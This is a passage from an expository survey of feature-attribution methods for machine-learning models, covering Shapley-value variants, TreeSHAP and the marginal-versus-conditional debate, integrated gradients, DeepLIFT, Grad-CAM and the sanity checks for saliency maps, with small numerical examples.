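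The last experiment used a network that classified handwritten digits. For each method, Lundberg and Lee erased the 20% of pixels whose removal should, according to the method's attributions, do most to shift the network's output from 8 to 3. They then measured the actual shift on 20 random images. Methods that approximated Shapley values more closely produced larger shifts. Lundberg and Lee left out LIME because they considered its use of superpixels unsuitable for the task.

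One of the three reviewers questioned that omission in the published reviews of Lundberg and Lee's paper. The reviewer pointed out that LIME and Kernel SHAP differ mainly in their weights, so adapting the code should have been easy. The same reviewer called the claim that SHAP explanations are superior "contentious" and thought Lundberg and Lee had chosen the two crowd-worker cases to favour SHAP. The reviewer gave the counterexample of part of an image network that outputs zero unless the image contains a certain pattern. It outputs zero for random noise, so a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may still give positive values to pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative values to the rest.

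This reviewer also found an error in one of the paper's algorithms, but praised the theory and Kernel SHAP's efficiency and supported acceptance. A later note says the authors had addressed the concerns. Another reviewer liked the three properties overall but thought local accuracy might be too restrictive.

### One prediction, many Shapley values

Even with symmetry added, the theorem applies only once somebody has decided how to represent an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee state that the solution is unique "for a given simplified input mapping". A different mapping gives a different value function, with its own unique Shapley values.

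The baseline in the sickness-score example was a patient with no symptoms. Suppose the baseline is instead a population in which half the people have a fever and, independently, half have a cough. The average score is then 3. Knowing only that the patient has a fever raises the expected score to 3.5, and so does knowing only that the patient has a cough. Fever now adds 0.5 if it is considered first and subtracts 1.5 if it is considered second, for an average of −0.5. Cough gets the same value. Both symptoms now appear to lower the score, even though the model and the patient are the same, because each comparison has its own unique set of correct Shapley values.

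Even the coding of a feature can change its attribution. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that includes a person's gender, and they explain each prediction by comparing the input with a row of zeros. Gender then contributes nothing to a man's prediction if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". They also noted that the axioms constrain the value function, while users want guarantees about the model. Under some value functions, a feature that the model never uses can get a large attribution. Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, compares the input with a single baseline and has its own uniqueness theorem, but the user still has to choose the baseline. The original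 uniqueness result does settle how to divide the total once the comparison is fixed, so "meaningless" is too strong. But it doesn't settle which comparison to make, and in the sickness-score example that choice determines the sign of the attribution.

### Fair shares and useful explanations

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) objected more broadly, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, that a good rule for sharing a payment is not necessarily a good way to explain a model.

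Part of the case against Shapley values is mathematical. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1, and each feature gets 0.5 because knowing only one of them leaves the expected product at zero. That is a reasonable way to share credit, but it hides a large difference in sensitivity. Raising the second input by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would increase it by only 1%.

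Duplicate features cause another problem under value functions that let one feature stand in for another. Suppose the patient's record lists the fever in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and knowing either entry counts as knowing the fever. Cough now comes first in a third of the orders instead of half, so its attribution falls from +1 to −1/3. Each fever entry gets about +1.17. The patient's score is still 2, but the duplicate entry has reversed the apparent effect of cough. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could differ in this way if only one included a feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

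The rest of Kumar and colleagues' case concerns what people want from an explanation. Someone with a disappointing score may want to know how to raise it. They consider a model with one feature, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1 across the population. The average output is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score further, but 2 is the maximum, and any change in x would lower it.

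People also tend to ask why one outcome happened rather than another. SHAP explains how an output differs from an average output, which may not match any actual person or case. Kumar and colleagues add that people prefer necessary causes to merely sufficient ones. They borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow long only at certain temperatures and with at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature is necessary for long wings, but neither mutation is. If long wings count as 1 and the baseline lacks all three causes, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The ranking is sensible, but each mutation still gets credit for an outcome that would have happened without it.

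Some of these objections have answers. Duplicate features are less of a problem if a user knows which one causes the other, because Frye, Feige and Rowat's method can then give all the credit to the cause, though Kumar and colleagues consider the need for such knowledge a serious limitation. Chen and colleagues accept that somebody has to define the game for a model, and they treat the definition as a choice that can reflect different aspects of the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey would require researchers to report such choices alongside the attributions. These responses clarify what a Shapley value measures, but a person still can't rely on it to work out how to raise a score. It averages changes over many combinations of features, and the person may be unable to make any of those changes.

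Another dispute is about what makes a feature relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. They found models for which exact Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, so better sampling can't remove the conflict. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

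A feature can be irrelevant by this definition and still have a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or has no debts, and an applicant has both a guarantor and debts. The guarantor alone ensures approval, so the debts are irrelevant. If all four combinations of guarantor and debts are equally likely, the Shapley values are +3/8 for the guarantor and −1/8 for the debts. Many people would find that reasonable, since having debts does lower the chance of approval when nobody knows whether the applicant has a guarantor.

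*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. It argues that a feature can have the largest Shapley value even when it appears in no minimal explanation and changing it does not help change the prediction. This is a stronger challenge than the lending example, because a user who takes the largest value to indicate the main reason for the decision would pick an irrelevant feature.

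## Exact Shapley values for tree models, and the dispute over absent features

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, and its estimates can vary between runs. For models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes the values exactly and quickly. But the exact values still depend on how one defines the model's output when a feature is unknown, and researchers have disagreed about that since 2019.

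### Why trees mattered

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether income is above 30,000, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages trees trained separately, while gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) call tree-based models the most popular non-linear models in use, with applications in finance, advertising, customer retention and supply chains. Tree ensembles do well on tables in which each column means something by itself, as in most business data. They are also hard to read because they can contain so many trees, such as the 6,765 in the paper's model of mortality risk.

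Older importance scores for trees could mislead. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed this with two small trees in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Tree A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Tree B is the same but adds 10 points for a cough, so cough matters more in tree B than in tree A. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

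In a 2014 blog post, Ando Saabas published a method that traces the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature at that split. Tree A splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average goes from 20 to 40 after the fever split and to 80 after the cough split. Tree B splits on cough first, and the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90.

| | Tree A: fever | Tree A: cough | Tree B: fever | Tree B: cough |
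|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas method | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The Saabas score for cough falls from 40 to 25 even though the model now relies on cough more. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over both orders in which the features can be introduced.

### One pass down the tree

TreeSHAP needs the tree's output for every set of known features. At a split on a known feature, it follows the patient's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. In tree A, only the leaf that holds 80 affects the result:

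| Known features | Share reaching the leaf of 80 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 20 |
| Fever | 1/2 | 40 |
| Cough | 1/2 | 40 |
| Both | 1 | 80 |

Evaluating the feature sets one by one takes time of order T · L · 2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and M is the number of features. TreeSHAP instead processes all the sets in a single pass down each tree. It records the share of sets that goes down each branch, separately for each set size, because the Shapley formula weights sets by size.

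At each leaf, the algorithm removes the path's features from this record one at a time to find how much knowing each feature changes the share that reaches the leaf. In tree A, knowing about the fever raises the share from 1/4 to 1/2 if the cough is unknown, and from 1/2 to 1 if it is known. The average rise is 3/8, so fever's Shapley value is 3/8 of the leaf's value of 80, or 30. For an ensemble, TreeSHAP adds the trees' results.

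This takes time of order T · L · D², where D is the maximum depth of any tree. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves. For 1,000 such trees and 100 features, the formula gives about 10⁸, compared with about 10³⁶ for the slow method. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that explaining one prediction by a model of this size took 0.08 seconds.

### The 2019 tests

The 2019 paper included a model that predicts whether patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to its final stage within four years. The data covered 10,745 visits and 333 features. TreeSHAP explains the model without sampling noise. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that sampling methods would have needed almost 2 CPU days to produce basic explanations with little random noise, and over 3 CPU years to measure interactions between features.

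TreeSHAP's developers also compared eight explanation methods on 21 metrics, using three types of model. TreeSHAP did best overall on the kidney data and on two synthetic datasets. Eighteen of the metrics keep or remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure the effect on the model's output or accuracy. The other three measure speed, local accuracy and consistency, and exact Shapley values have the last two properties by definition. The developers designed the benchmark themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an independent comparison. The results also depend on how a metric hides a feature. Some metrics replace the hidden feature with an estimate based on correlated features, and the developers acknowledge that this favors explanations that credit those features.

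A separate test compared the explanations with human intuition. Thirty-three people divided a sickness score among fever, cough and headache in 12 scenarios, three patients for each of four simple models. Shapley-based methods matched the consensus answer in all 12, while the Saabas method differed clearly in several. The methods used a comparison population with independent symptoms, so the test couldn't show which answer people prefer when symptoms tend to occur together.

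### From single predictions to the whole model

Because TreeSHAP is fast, users can explain every prediction in a dataset and combine the results. A SHAP summary plot ranks features by their total absolute SHAP value. Each feature has a row with one dot per prediction. A dot's horizontal position shows the feature's SHAP value for that prediction, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low.

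Lundberg and colleagues made such a plot for the mortality model, which they trained on 14,407 Americans first examined in the 1970s. Age ranked first and sex second. Being male added about as much predicted risk as seven extra years of age. Blood protein ranked low overall but greatly raised the predicted risk of a few people, an effect that a bar chart of averages would hide.

The same approach can explain a model's errors. In a simulated deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, the researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not apparent from the model's overall error, but a plot of the room feature's contribution to that error showed when it began.

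SHAP interaction values separate a feature's own effect from its joint effects with other features. For two features, the joint effect is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

For the sickness score 5F + 5C − 8FC, the interaction effect for a patient with both symptoms, measured against a symptom-free baseline, is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. Interaction values report this separately from each symptom's own effect of +5, whereas the ordinary SHAP value adds half the interaction to that effect, giving +1 for each symptom. In the mortality model, interaction values showed that the difference in risk between men and women was largest at about age 60. Computing them takes about M times as long as computing ordinary SHAP values.

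By 2018, the gradient-boosting libraries XGBoost and LightGBM had added TreeSHAP, so many people who trained tree models already had it in their software.

### Two meanings of "unknown"

There are two main rules for the value function v(S), where S is the set of known features. With x as the input to explain and X as a random case from the data, they are:

- **Marginal (or interventional):** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Keep the known features fixed and draw the others from the whole population, ignoring any correlation with the known ones.
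- **Conditional (or observational):** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Average the model's output over cases that share the known features.

The rules agree when features are independent. Suppose instead that fever and cough always occur together, in half of all patients, and that a model outputs 4 for a patient with fever and 0 otherwise. It doesn't use cough. For a sick patient, the two rules give:

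| Known | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Fever | 4 | 4 |
| Cough | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| **Credit to fever** | **2** | **1** |
| **Credit to cough** | **0** | **1** |

The rules differ only when cough alone is known. The marginal rule still assigns a 50% chance of fever, whereas under the conditional rule the cough implies fever, so cough gets part of the credit.

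In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule but usually computed the marginal one, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. The original TreeSHAP added a third rule. Its averages below each split use only the training cases that reached that split, so they reflect some but not all of the correlation between features. In this example, TreeSHAP would give cough no credit if the tree split only on fever. Sundararajan and Najmi found the assumption behind TreeSHAP unclear, and Lundberg told them by email that it treats features as following "the distribution generated by the tree". TreeSHAP's original values are therefore exact only under this third rule.

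### The case for each rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal rule with an example equivalent to the one above. They consider it wrong to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. They reason causally that a model's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure an input's influence is to set it to a value and leave the others unchanged. Changing only the cough entry in the patient's record doesn't change the output. This argument requires no knowledge of what causes fevers or coughs in the real world. The argument also implies that the marginal rule, which SHAP's software had used as an approximation, is the correct rule.

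Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend the conditional rule. They want v(S) to represent the output someone should expect from the model if they know only the features in S. Someone who knows only about the cough should expect 4. The marginal rule also runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a cough without a fever in this example. The model has no training data for such cases, so its outputs may be meaningless.

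The way a method treats absent features can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, many of them correlated. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method lowered it most under ordinary Kernel SHAP.

Each side also ran experiments that favoured its own rule, but neither set can settle the dispute. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct attribution to be a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what the marginal rule gives. Aas and colleagues measured errors against conditional Shapley values. In one simulation with ten features, the average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 1.181 for TreeSHAP and 0.199 for their best method. This is good evidence that their method estimated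 conditional values well and that TreeSHAP didn't, but it doesn't show that conditional values make better explanations.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi considered averaging over training cases that match the known features exactly. If no other patient shares any of a patient's feature values, such as blood pressure, one known feature is enough to identify that patient. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, yet the other seven also received credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches reduces the problem, but requires choosing how similar they must be.

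### Choosing a rule

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), SHAP's developers proposed choosing between marginal and conditional values according to the purpose of the explanation. A loan applicant wants to know why the model made its prediction, and in the paper's lending experiment, marginal values were the better guide to changing that prediction. A biologist may care more about which genes are related to an outcome than about which ones the model uses. In the paper's gene activity experiment, conditional values found more of the relevant genes when the model was a Lasso regression, which tends to use few features. But marginal values found more of them than they had with Lasso when the researchers switched to a regression that spreads its weights across correlated genes, so changing the model can provide some of the same benefit.

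The developers concluded that being true to the model is best for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting in which people use it, making its effects on real populations harder to assess. This is a reasonable concern in an audit for discrimination. If a lender's model uses postcodes that closely track race, but not race itself, marginal values give race no credit. Conditional values can reveal the association if the auditor adds race to the data, but they can't show whether the model uses race directly, so an auditor may need both kinds of value.

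Recent papers still disagree about which rule is standard. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal rule the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional one has become standard. Both cite Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, which defined SHAP values with the conditional rule but computed them with the marginal one.

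The marginal rule dominates recent research and the most widely used software, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, attributes the marginal rule's persistence to much simpler computation and easy-to-use software. *InstaSHAP* (2025), however, adopts the conditional rule, arguing that marginal values overemphasise the model's formula at the expense of the statistical patterns in the data.

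Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values for debugging a model and conditional values for asking how informative a feature is in the observed data. Users have to check the software's settings and version to find out which rule produced a set of TreeSHAP values. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the default was the tree-based rule in the 2019 version and is the marginal rule in recent releases. A software update can therefore change the "exact" SHAP values for the same model and data.

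## Gradient-based attribution for neural networks

TreeSHAP is fast because it uses the structure of decision trees. Neural networks allow a different shortcut, since one backward pass computes the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature, as in the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Most attribution methods designed for neural networks start from this gradient and differ in how they correct its faults.

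### Where the gradient misleads

If fever (F) and cough (C) can take any value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means a moderate symptom, the gradient of the sickness score 5F + 5C − 8FC with respect to fever is 5 − 8C. For a patient with both symptoms at full strength, the gradients for fever and cough are both −3.

These gradients are correct. If the fever eased slightly, the score would rise by 3 points per unit. But the gradients don't divide the score between the symptoms, since they add up to −6 and the patient's score is 2. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, as people do with the weights of a linear model. Here it also gives −3 for each symptom, because both values are 1.

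Gradients fail more badly where a function saturates, meaning its output stops responding to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x appears irrelevant, although it accounts for the whole output.

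Hiding one feature at a time doesn't solve this, as the "1 OR 1" example showed. Gradients can also jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a ReLU that switches on when its input passes 10. Gradient × input assigns that input an attribution of zero just below 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output barely changes.

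### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed collecting gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input itself. Their method, integrated gradients, starts at a baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the input x. It averages each feature's gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

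Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the change in x is 2, so the attribution to x is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

For the sickness score, take the symptom-free patient as the baseline. Both symptoms then grow together:

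| α | Fever and cough | Score | Gradient for each symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |

The gradient averages 1 over the whole line, so each symptom gets +1. The plain gradient of −3 is only the last row.

In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to come within 5% of its exact value, though a translation network took 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in output and using more points if they don't.

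The argument for the method rests on axioms, much like the argument for SHAP:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients fail this in the saturated example.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness, the counterpart of SHAP's local accuracy: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Any complete method also satisfies sensitivity.

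Path methods add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Friedman that only these methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the rule that an unused feature gets zero. They prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. But they acknowledge that averages over several paths can satisfy all the same conditions. The Shapley value is such an average, so the axioms are not enough to choose between integrated gradients and SHAP.

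Both methods come from the theory of cost sharing. Integrated gradients corresponds to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for dividing a project's cost among participants with different demands. The Aumann–Shapley rule raises everyone's demand together, in proportion, rather than bringing in participants one at a time, and charges each participant for the extra cost that their own increase causes along the way. On a plot of fever against cough, the Shapley value averages over two routes along the edges of a square, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal between the same two corners.

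For the sickness score, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each symptom +1, as must any complete method that treats the two symptoms alike. The two methods differ on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value attributes 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

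Integrated gradients has a clearer advantage in computation. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features, following even one order of features for a Shapley estimate takes 10,000 runs of the network. Those runs also use unrealistic inputs that mix pixels from the picture and the baseline. Integrated gradients instead uses dimmed copies of the whole picture, which are also unusual but keep the objects intact.

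### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline is 1/2 for each symptom instead of 0, its score is 3. Along the line from this baseline to the patient with both symptoms, the gradient falls from +1 to −3 and averages −1. Each symptom changes by 1/2, so each gets −0.5. The sign flips, as it did for Shapley values when the comparison changed. Completeness requires this because the patient's score of 2 is above the old baseline's score of 0 but below the new baseline's score of 3.

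Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding. A low score isn't enough, because tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope could make the network give "elephant" a score of zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant picture might reflect peculiarities of the altered photograph.

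A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, a completely black pixel gets no credit even if the network recognises a bird by its black feathers. A baseline of random noise avoids this, but Sundararajan and colleagues thought black could give cleaner pictures of edges. Sarpong and Commey list further variants, such as paths that adapt to the model or pass through blurred versions of the image, but each replaces one choice with another.

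Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms to justify integrated gradients partly because they found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. Their applications to real networks are mostly examples that look reasonable. On a photograph of a retina, the attributions concentrated on lesions, especially their edges. In another example, a network that sorted questions by type had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

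A chemistry network provides better evidence, because its attributions led researchers to a design flaw. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. The researchers found that the network didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also measures differences from a baseline, which they call a reference. It runs the network on the reference and on the actual input, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, dividing the difference in output among the neurons of each layer, down to the inputs. The contributions at each layer add up to the difference in output, so DeepLIFT satisfies completeness.

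The calculation uses multipliers. If a difference Δx in one neuron contributes C to the difference in another, the multiplier is C/Δx. It resembles a gradient, but for a change of a definite size. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as gradients do:

m(x → z) = Σ m(x → y) · m(y → z), summed over the neurons y between x and z

For a component with a single input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/2, and x gets a contribution of 1. Integrated gradients gives the same contribution but requires averaging over intermediate points.

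Like integrated gradients, the Rescale rule gives all the credit for a minimum to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum. Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, separates the positive and negative influences on a neuron and averages the effect of adding each one before and after the other, which amounts to a small Shapley calculation inside each neuron.

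A network can compute the minimum of two inputs as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With inputs of 3 and 1 and a reference of zeros, the ReLU receives +3 from the first input and −1 from the second. Adding the +3 first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3, and adding it after the −1 raises the output from 0 to 2, so its average effect is 2.5. Adding the −1 first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its average effect is −0.5. Because the network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, the first input gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the second gets 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

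Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Like Lundberg and Lee, they erased pixels to turn one digit into another. Over 1,000 images, RevealCancel produced the largest shifts toward the target digit. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation was rare in this network.

They also trained a network on simulated DNA, and one of its tasks was to detect whether a sequence contained both of two short patterns. Like a minimum, the answer depends on two things at once. Integrated gradients, gradient × input and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns no positive credit. RevealCancel fixed this, but it worked best when used only in the later, fully connected layer, with the Rescale rule in the earlier layers to reduce noise. The user therefore has to choose rules as well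 as a reference. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. It uses the average input as the reference and passes Shapley values for small parts of the network backwards.

DeepLIFT departs from implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that always give the same output:

- First network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Second network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

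For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1. With a reference of zeros and the Rescale rule, the attributions are:

| Method | First network: x₁ | First network: x₂ | Second network: x₁ | Second network: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

This happens because the chain rule holds for gradients but generally not for finite differences. Layer-wise relevance propagation has the same problem, but SHAP and SmoothGrad don't, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

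How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. If two training runs produce networks that behave identically, an applicant refused a loan by either should presumably get the same explanation. But somebody studying how a network reaches its answer may want an explanation that differs when the internal steps differ, which implementation invariance rules out by design.

### Grad-CAM

The methods so far trace the output back to individual pixels, which can produce speckled maps. Grad-CAM stops earlier. An image network turns the picture into a stack of small grids, or channels, each recording where some pattern occurs. The last of these layers respond to fairly complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still keep track of position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build a heat map from such a layer in four steps:

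1. Compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every channel A.
2. Average these gradients over each channel's Z cells to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Add up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).
4. Stretch the result to the size of the picture.

The ReLU in the third step keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the cat and the map for "dog" highlights the dog. But the maps are coarse. For VGG-16, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a standard 224 × 224 image. Such a map can locate a cat but can't show whether the network used the cat's stripes to identify it.

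To add detail to the Grad-CAM map, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation that discards negative gradients at every ReLU. They named the product Guided Grad-CAM and used it in their studies with human participants.

In one study, 43 crowd workers saw maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which kind each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Guided Grad-CAM was an improvement, but guessing would give about 50%, so the maps were still often ambiguous.

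In another study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on pictures that both had classified correctly. They rated VGG-16's reliability relative to AlexNet's on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. Workers could therefore largely identify the better network without Grad-CAM.

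Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with the effect of covering patches of each image, across 2,510 images. The rank correlations were all low, but they were higher for Grad-CAM (0.254) and Guided Grad-CAM (0.261) than for guided backpropagation (0.168).

In one practical example, researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It reached 82% accuracy on new pictures, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps pointed to a real problem, although counting errors by gender would also have shown that the network misclassified female doctors as nurses.

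A Grad-CAM map doesn't indicate how much probability the network assigns to a label, and it can look convincing even when that probability is close to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned a probability of over 99.99% to the label "airliner". The maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness, but the network now gave the dog's breed a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

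### SmoothGrad and XRAI

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of a picture and averages their gradient maps. The noise is typically 10–20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that averaging also makes maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation look more coherent. Averaging doesn't make the gradients add up to the output. For the sickness score, for example, averaging over noise centred on zero still gives −3 for each symptom. XRAI, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, divides a picture into overlapping regions, adds up integrated gradients within each region and ranks the regions. Google later offered XRAI alongside integrated gradients in its cloud explanation service.

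### The sanity checks

Most people judged these methods by looking at the maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) warned that this is unreliable, because an edge detector can produce a similar picture without a model. They proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The experiments used an Inception network for photographs and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

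| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Passed: the maps changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Failed: the maps hardly changed when the weights became random |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Mixed: the signs changed, but the outline of the picture remained |

Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out a bird in their maps after the weights in several blocks of the Inception network were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so even a random gradient yields a map that resembles the image. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail such randomization tests can't help with tasks such as debugging.

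The failure of Guided Grad-CAM also weakens the evidence from the human studies of Grad-CAM, which used that version. Workers may have been responding partly to crisp outlines that came from the photograph rather than from anything the network had learned. They distinguished VGG-16 from AlexNet, but those networks differ in design as well as learned weights, and a map can reflect the design alone.

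### Disputes over the test

A shorter workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had already reported that random and trained networks produced similar maps. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to develop, and traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis.

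The analysis ignored signs, so a pixel that switched from being evidence for a digit to evidence against it counted as unchanged. It also included black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and get zero attribution from any network when the baseline is black. These shared zeros raise the correlation between any two maps. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as the weights became random. When they ignored signs but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4, the same as for two random gradients multiplied by the same image.

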